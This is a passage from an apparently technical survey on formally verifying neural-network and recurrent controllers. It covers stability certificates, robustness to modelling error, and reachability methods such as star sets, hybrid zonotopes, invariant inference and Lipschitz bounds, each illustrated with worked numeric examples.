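whereas the sector bound allows every value between 0 and s. Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025), in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, describe the whole closed loop with such polynomial conditions. The plant has to be polynomial too. They then look for a polynomial Lyapunov function V that satisfies V(x(k)) - V(x(k+1)) ≥ |x(k)|² whenever the conditions hold. To prove that a polynomial is never negative, a solver tries to write it as a sum of squares, which is again a semidefinite program. V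 may also contain the outputs of the neurons, so its shape can change where a neuron switches on or off.

For a regional certificate, V needs to decrease only inside a chosen set. A non-negative V that does so can still fail to prove stability, as Detailleur and colleagues illustrate with the unstable system x(k+1) = 2x(k) on the set |x| ≤ 1/2. The function V(x) = (x² - 4)²/5 is never negative and falls by at least x² at every step within the set, yet the state moves away from zero. V decreases along the way because it is largest at the centre of the set, where it equals 3.2, and drops to 2.81 at the edge.

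To catch this, we also check whether there is a level γ above V(0) such that all states with V(x) ≤ γ lie inside the chosen set. If one exists, a state that starts in this smaller region can't leave it, because V would have to rise, and the region is then part of the region of attraction. In the example no such γ exists, because V(2) = 0, so the region includes x = 2 whichever level we choose.

*Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that enlarges the estimated region of attraction directly, instead of first choosing a set that may not contain a good estimate. The paper also shows that the method can handle recurrent equilibrium networks (RENs), and therefore recurrent controllers. Because tanh has no exact polynomial description, the paper proposes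 replacing it with activation functions that have a similar shape and can be described exactly by polynomials.

More precise certificates take more computation. For a plant with four states and one control signal, and a recurrent controller with 16 state components and 16 neurons, the conditions involve 74 variables, because each quantity appears at two successive steps. If every polynomial is quadratic, the solver works with a matrix of 75 rows. If the polynomials include all terms up to degree four, the matrix has 2,850 rows and about four million distinct entries. Some such growth is probably unavoidable for a method that can certify every stable loop. Detailleur and colleagues recall that deciding whether a closed loop is stable is NP-hard in general, even if the controller is a single neuron.

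### When the machine differs from the model

All of these certificates are theorems about a set of equations, but the equations describe a real machine only approximately, and a small error can matter. For the plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) with |u(k)| ≤ 1, a start at 4.5 lies inside the region of attraction. If the true coefficient is 1.25, the region ends at 4, and a state that starts at 4.5 diverges whatever the controller does.

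The Youla construction depends on its model in a similar way. In the example above, suppose the plant's true coefficient is 0.5 + δ while the controller still predicts with 0.5. The prediction error now contains a term δx, which the controller can influence, so the network is in a feedback loop again. At δ = 0.1 the closed loop has an eigenvalue of 1, and for larger δ it is unstable. Without a controller, this plant would be stable up to δ = 0.5.

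Certifying a whole set of plants at once allows for errors in the model. If the model is correct, a lasting disturbance of size 1 on the plant raises the prediction error to at most 2, the controller's state to at most 4 and the plant's state to at most 2(1 + 4) = 10. An error δ in the plant's coefficient acts like a disturbance of size |δx|, where x is the plant's state. If |δ| is below 0.1, this disturbance shrinks as it feeds back through the loop, and it dies out. The loop is therefore stable for every coefficient between 0.4 and 0.6, even if the coefficient keeps changing within this range. The sensitivity limit in the method of Wang and colleagues is useful in practice because a lower limit leaves room for a larger modelling error. The block Δ in the method of Gu and colleagues serves the same purpose.

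Gokhale and colleagues bound the error that remains when a parameter of the model is wrong. Suppose the neuron used as a plant above also receives an unknown constant input inside its tanh, and the observer's value for it is off by 0.01. The estimate then ends up within 0.02 of the true state, and the plant within 0.06 of where it would settle with perfect state feedback. However, the theorem assumes that a parameter error has a limited effect on the observer at every state. This holds for an unknown constant input but not for a wrong coefficient in front of x, because the effect of that error grows with x. The calculation with δ shows that such an error can destroy stability.

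An uncertainty bound helps only against the kinds of error it describes. The controller u(k) = -1.2x(k) brings the plant with coefficient 1.2 to zero in a single step, as long as the control signal stays within its limits. If the uncertainty bound covered only a range of coefficients around 1.2, this controller would have a comfortable stability margin. But if the measurement arrives one step late, the loop becomes x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) - 1.2x(k-1), whose eigenvalues have absolute value 1.095, and it oscillates with growing amplitude. The lower-gain controller u(k) = -0.5x(k) is stable with and without the delay. A designer who includes the delay among the possible plants would discover the first controller's instability before building anything.

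A controller is harder to certify for a larger set of plants. With the method of Gu and colleagues, the linear part of the controller has to stabilise every plant in the set by itself. For example, a fixed rule u(k) = -cx(k) stabilises the plant x(k+1) = ax(k) + u(k) only if a is within 1 of c, so no single c works for every a from 0 to 2.5. A recurrent network might do better by identifying its plant from measurements, but their LMI would not account for this.

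An engineer also has to justify the bound itself. A single violation of the inequality in recorded data from the machine refutes the bound, but no finite recording can confirm that it holds under all future conditions. The tests by Gu and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues do not show how serious this problem is in practice, because both ran in simulation on plants that satisfied the certificates' assumptions by construction.

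## Computing every state a controller can reach in a fixed time

Stability certificates concern long-run behaviour, but an engineer may only need to know that a robot arm will not hit a wall in the next two seconds. Reachability analysis checks whether any starting state in a given set can lead to an unsafe state within T steps.

Stability is neither sufficient nor necessary for passing this test. The stable pair of ReLU neurons with a weight of 10 between them can exceed a safety limit of 5 before its state decays. A ReLU neuron with self-weight 1.1 and no input is unstable, but its state stays below 3 for 11 steps from any starting value up to 1.

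The reachable set at step t contains every state the system can be in after t steps. Exact methods compute this set, while over-approximate methods compute a larger set that contains it. If the larger set does not touch the unsafe region, the reachable set does not either, so an over-approximation can prove safety. If it does touch the region, the overlap may contain only states the system never reaches. A method is sound if it never certifies an unsafe system, and complete if it can certify every safe one. Over-approximate methods are sound but not complete. Simulation can find a violation but cannot prove that none exists.

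### Why separate bounds on each component fail

The cheapest over-approximation keeps a lower and an upper bound for each component of the state. Take the linear recurrence

x₁(k+1) = 0.636[x₁(k) - x₂(k)]
x₂(k+1) = 0.636[x₁(k) + x₂(k)],

which rotates the plane by 45 degrees and shrinks it by a factor of 0.9. Let both components start between -1 and 1, so that the starting set is a square. After ten steps the square has turned by 450 degrees, its sides are parallel to the axes again, and both components lie within 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 of zero.

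With separate bounds, each new component can be 0.636 + 0.636 ≈ 1.27 times as large as the old limit. After ten steps the limit is 1.27¹⁰ ≈ 11, about 32 times the true limit. The first step gives the correct limit for each component, but its box has corners such as (1.27, 1.27) that no trajectory reaches, and the next step carries these false corners further out. Engineers call this the wrapping effect. The spectral-norm test gives a much tighter bound here. The norm is 0.9, so no state is more than 0.49 from zero after ten steps.

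In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) measured the wrapping effect on a simulated rover with a feedforward controller. They used two tools to compute the states from which the rover could hit an obstacle. One replaced the set with boxes after every step. The other solved a partial differential equation on a grid of states. The set computed with boxes was 1.9 times as large as the one computed on the grid for a horizon of 0.5 seconds, and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. The grid is hard to use with recurrent controllers because the controller's state adds dimensions. The rover's three variables needed a million grid points, and a controller with 16 state components would raise this to 10³⁸.

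For a linear system, we can avoid the wrapping effect by writing every state as a function of the initial state and calculating bounds only at the end. A neural network's activation function makes this harder.

### Unrolling the network

In a ReLU network, the difficulty comes from undecided neurons, whose input is positive for some states in the set and negative for others. All other neurons are linear on the set. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains that ReLU turns a collection of polytopes (convex sets with flat sides) into another such collection. The exact reachable set therefore consists of finitely many polytopes, but each undecided neuron can double their number.

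Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, make one copy of the recurrent layer for each time step and join the copies into a feedforward network. A solver then looks for a start that leads to a violation. For an undecided neuron y = ReLU(s), with s between α < 0 and β > 0, the usual constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ s, y ≤ βδ, y ≤ s - α(1 - δ),

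where δ is either 0 or 1. If δ = 1, they force y = s, and if δ = 0, they force y = 0. Everything else is linear, so the whole question becomes a mixed-integer linear program. A solution is a concrete run that violates the requirement, and if there is none, the system is safe for T steps.

The method is therefore sound and complete for a fixed horizon, provided that linear constraints describe the plant and its measurements. It can check, for example, that a cart is within 10 units of the start of its track after five steps, or that one condition holds until another becomes true. But the number of neurons grows with the horizon, and the worst-case solving time grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

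### Finding an invariant

An invariant is a statement that is true at the start and stays so after every step. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) uses an invariant to avoid copying the network. Its simplest example is a neuron that adds its input to its previous value and applies ReLU. The inputs lie between -3 and 3, and the output must stay below 16 for five steps.

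The proposed invariant is that the value stored before step t is at most 3(t - 1). It is true at t = 1, when the stored value is zero. If it is true at step t, the new value is at most 3(t - 1) + 3 = 3t, which is the invariant for step t + 1. The output at step 5 is therefore at most 15.

For a larger network, the method replaces each stored value with an ordinary input whose range comes from the invariant, and adds an input for the time t. The resulting feedforward network therefore has only one extra neuron, whatever the horizon. A standard verification tool first checks that the invariant still holds after one step, then that it implies the safety requirement. The bound must be loosened if the first check fails and tightened if the second does. A binary search finds a suitable slope when there is only one stored value. When a layer has several, changing one bound can invalidate another,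 so an optimiser chooses all the slopes together.

On a small speaker-recognition network, this method answered a query about 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while a tool based on unrolling had not finished after 24 hours. Jacoby and colleagues also tested six networks of about 220 neurons over 2 to 20 steps. They checked whether changing each input by at most 0.01 could make the second-ranked speaker overtake the first. Of 2,850 queries, the method proved 1,919 safe and left 931 undecided. The median query took 5.4 seconds and the longest took 95 minutes. The queries did not cover the other 18 speakers, so a proof does not rule out misclassification as one of them.

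The method proved fewer queries at longer horizons, because its bounds grow linearly with time while the neurons' values usually do not. For x(k+1) = ReLU(0.5x(k) + u(k)) with u at most 1, the state never exceeds 2 if it starts at zero. The tightest bound of the form α(t - 1) has α = 1, which allows a state of 19 at step 20. The constant bound x ≤ 2 is also an invariant, and a much better one, but the method does not search for bounds of that form.

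### Following the set with stars

Each star set contains states of the form x = c + a₁v₁ + ... + a_mv_m, where c and the vectors v_i are fixed and the numbers a_i satisfy linear constraints. A linear map changes only c and the v_i, so star sets avoid the wrapping effect on linear systems. For the rotating square, a₁ and a₂ stay between -1 and 1 while the two vectors rotate and shrink.

Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, apply this to ReLU networks without unrolling them. At each step, they multiply the set of previous states and the set of new inputs by their respective weight matrices, then add every element of one resulting set to every element of the other. If a neuron's input can be either positive or negative within a star, they split the star in two. One part keeps the states for which the input is positive, and the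 other sets the neuron's output to zero. With n recurrent neurons and p outputs, the exact set after T steps has up to 2^(Tn+p) stars. For ten neurons, one output and ten steps, this is about 10³⁰, although there are far fewer if most neurons' inputs don't change sign within a star.

To avoid splitting, one can let δ in the constraints above take any value between 0 and 1. The exact graph of ReLU, a line with one bend, then becomes a triangle with the upper edge

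y ≤ β(s - α)/(β - α).

If s lies between -1 and 1, the triangle allows y to be as large as 0.5 at s = 0, where the true output is zero. Tran and colleagues report that their exact method was ten times as fast as the unrolling tool, and that the over-approximate version was 100 to 5,000 times as fast as existing methods. *NNV* (2020) presents the toolbox they extended and also describes over-approximations for tanh and sigmoid. The toolbox offers an even looser version of the approximation. According to *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026), a parameter controls how much looser it is, and setting it to zero gives the ordinary approximation.

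### Hybrid zonotopes and pairs of states

The star method for recurrent networks treats each new input as independent of the state. This is right for a classifier that processes a disturbed recording, but a controller's input depends on its earlier outputs. If x lies between -1 and 1 and the controller outputs u = -1.2x, the plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) goes to zero in one step. If we treat x and u as independent, we instead get a range of -2.4 to 2.4 for the next state.

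Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, preserve the dependence. They describe a set by

x = c + Gξ + Hδ, subject to Aξ + Bδ = b,

where every entry of ξ lies between -1 and 1, and every entry of δ is either -1 or 1. Such a set is a hybrid zonotope. Each choice of δ gives one convex piece, so n binary variables can describe up to 2ⁿ pieces in a single formula, where the exact star method would list them one by one.

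Their method computes the state-pair set, which contains every pair (x(1), x(t)) of a starting state and the state it leads to at time t:

1. Describe the permitted starting states as a hybrid zonotope, with all hidden states of the networks at zero.
2. For each layer, combine its previous state with the current output of the layer below. Both depend on the same start, so their descriptions share variables, and the method keeps these variables shared.
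3. Bound the input to every neuron. A decided ReLU is linear. For an undecided one, insert its exact graph.
4. Use the output of the last layer as the next plant state, and repeat.
5. Pair the final description with that of the starting states.

An undecided ReLU needs a binary variable to select one of its two straight segments, because its graph is a bent line, which is not convex. Each undecided ReLU also adds four continuous variables and three equations. The result stays exact even if the bounds in step 3 are rough, and the only harm is that more neurons may count as undecided.

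The forward reachable set contains the second entries of all pairs whose first entry lies in the chosen starting set. The backward reachable set contains the first entries of all pairs whose second entry lies in a target region. For example, suppose the one-step system x(2) = ReLU(x(1)) starts between -1 and 1, and the target region is 0.5 to 1. The exact backward reachable set is then also 0.5 to 1, but replacing the exact graph with the triangle gives the larger set 0 to 1.

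The user can limit the number of binary variables to N. The method ranks the undecided ReLUs of all layers and time steps by the area of their triangles, -αβ/2. It represents the N ReLUs with the largest areas exactly and uses triangles for the rest. A neuron with inputs between -1 and 1 has area 0.5, and one with inputs between -0.1 and 2 has area 0.1, so the method would use a triangle for the 0.1 neuron before the 0.5 one. Raising N never makes the computed set larger, and the set is exact once N reaches the number of undecided ReLUs. The area is only a rule of thumb, because it does not reflect how strongly a neuron affects the final state.

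A lower limit makes safety checks faster, because the solver has to check for each time step whether the reachable set overlaps the unsafe region. In the worst case it tries every combination of the binary variables, and each additional variable doubles the number of combinations.

Zhang and Xu illustrate the effect of N with a ten-neuron network that imitates a controlled object whose acceleration is the control signal. The reachable set they computed for step 5 shrank as they raised N through five values. Their main example has two carts connected by springs and dampers, with four plant states and two control forces. A recurrent network with 4 units imitates the carts, and another with 8 units imitates a controller that plans ahead. In the starting set, each position has a range of 0.5 and each velocity a range of 0.25. The number of undecided ReLUs rose from 3 at step 2 to 9 at step 5.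 The four updates involve 48 hidden ReLUs in total, but because only 9 were undecided, the solver has to consider at most 2⁹ = 512 combinations instead of 2⁴⁸. The computed sets were exact with N = 9 and visibly larger with N = 2.

They also chose a small unsafe region and computed the backward set at step 5, which contains all starting states that lead there. Running these states forward gives all the unsafe sequences. Just to check safety, the forward direction usually takes less computation, because the backward direction first needs a state-pair set for all permitted states, and more ReLUs are undecided over a larger set. The backward direction is more useful after a failed check, when an engineer wants to know which starting states to avoid.

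There is still little evidence that the method is practical. Zhang and Xu report no run times, so their examples show how much the limit reduces accuracy but not how much time it saves. The cart example covers only 0.4 seconds. The sets also describe the network that imitates the carts, and the method does not account for the difference between this network and the carts.

### Certified limits on sensitivity

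Sometimes we need only a limit on how far the output can move from a known run. A Lipschitz constant L provides this limit, because if the inputs and the starting state change by a total distance d, the output changes by at most Ld. Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, compute a certified value of L for a fixed number of steps. They unroll the network, apply the slope bound to every neuron at every step with its own multiplier, and use a semidefinite program to find the smallest L² provable from these inequalities. This also works for tanh, for which the exact set methods are not available.

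They tested the method on 100 networks trained to predict the water levels in three connected tanks, over sequences of 1 to 100 steps. For comparison, they used gradient ascent to search for the pair of inputs with the greatest sensitivity. The certified bound was less than 1% above the search result for one step and about 30% above it for long sequences. The true constant lies between the two values, so the bound overestimates it by at most these percentages. Sampling ten million random pairs gave a lower estimate than the search, and the gap widened with sequence length. Using the known range of the inputs tightened the certified bound by only 1.1% on average.

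Sensitivity was highest for short sequences, because an error in the starting state had not yet faded. This matters in model predictive control, where a controller restarts its model from a new state estimate at every step. A bound computed for a perfectly known starting state would not include this effect.

The distance d covers the whole input sequence. If one input is off by 0.01 at each of 100 steps, d is √100 × 0.01 = 0.1, so L = 2 limits the change in the final output to 0.2. The bound applies only to the final output, and bounding the output at every step takes a separate calculation for each sequence length. Training also kept the spectral norm below 1, so the results do not show how tight the bounds are for networks whose norm is 1 or more. For a controller, the unrolled model would also have to include the plant.

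### When a finite calculation covers all time

If the set of states reachable at step m lies inside the set at an earlier step j, any state reachable after step m is also reachable after step j, so the sets up to step m - 1 contain all future states. This requires the equations and the range of permitted inputs to stay the same over time. If the sets are over-approximations, each must also contain every state reachable in one step from the previous set.

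In the rotation example, the square turns into a diamond after one step and into a smaller square after two. The smaller square lies inside the original, so the original square and the diamond together contain every state the system can ever reach, and neither component ever exceeds 1.27. Interval boxes would never give this bound because they get larger at every step.

The comparison must include the controller's memory. Zhang and Xu's state-pair sets record only the plant's state, so a later set lying inside an earlier one would not be enough. The plant could return near its starting position while the controller's memory is still building up a signal that will later push the plant away.

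Another way to cover all time is to compute reachable sets until they lie inside a certified region of attraction that the state cannot leave. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio) gives a complete method for a fixed horizon and a sound one for unlimited time, both for ReLU recurrent controllers. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti) extends verification to state-space models and to requirements in linear temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "the vehicle eventually reaches the dock and never leaves the track".

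### Reading an inconclusive answer

If an over-approximate set touches the unsafe region, the first step is to simulate the system from a candidate start, which the solver can usually supply. This takes almost no time. If the run enters the unsafe region, the system is unsafe. If it doesn't, another start may still be unsafe, or the overlap may come entirely from the approximation.

A tighter calculation can often tell these cases apart. We can raise the limit on binary variables, try a different kind of invariant or split the starting set. If a neuron's input lies between -1 and 1, splitting the set where this input is zero makes the neuron decided in both halves, so no triangle is needed. But halving the range of each of 20 variables gives about a million smaller problems, so it is better to split only the variables that affect undecided neurons.

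For the 931 open queries in the speaker-recognition test, Jacoby and colleagues could not tell whether the networks were vulnerable or the linear invariants were too weak, so an open query does not show that a network is vulnerable. A query also stays open if the solver runs out of time, even when the method is complete in principle.
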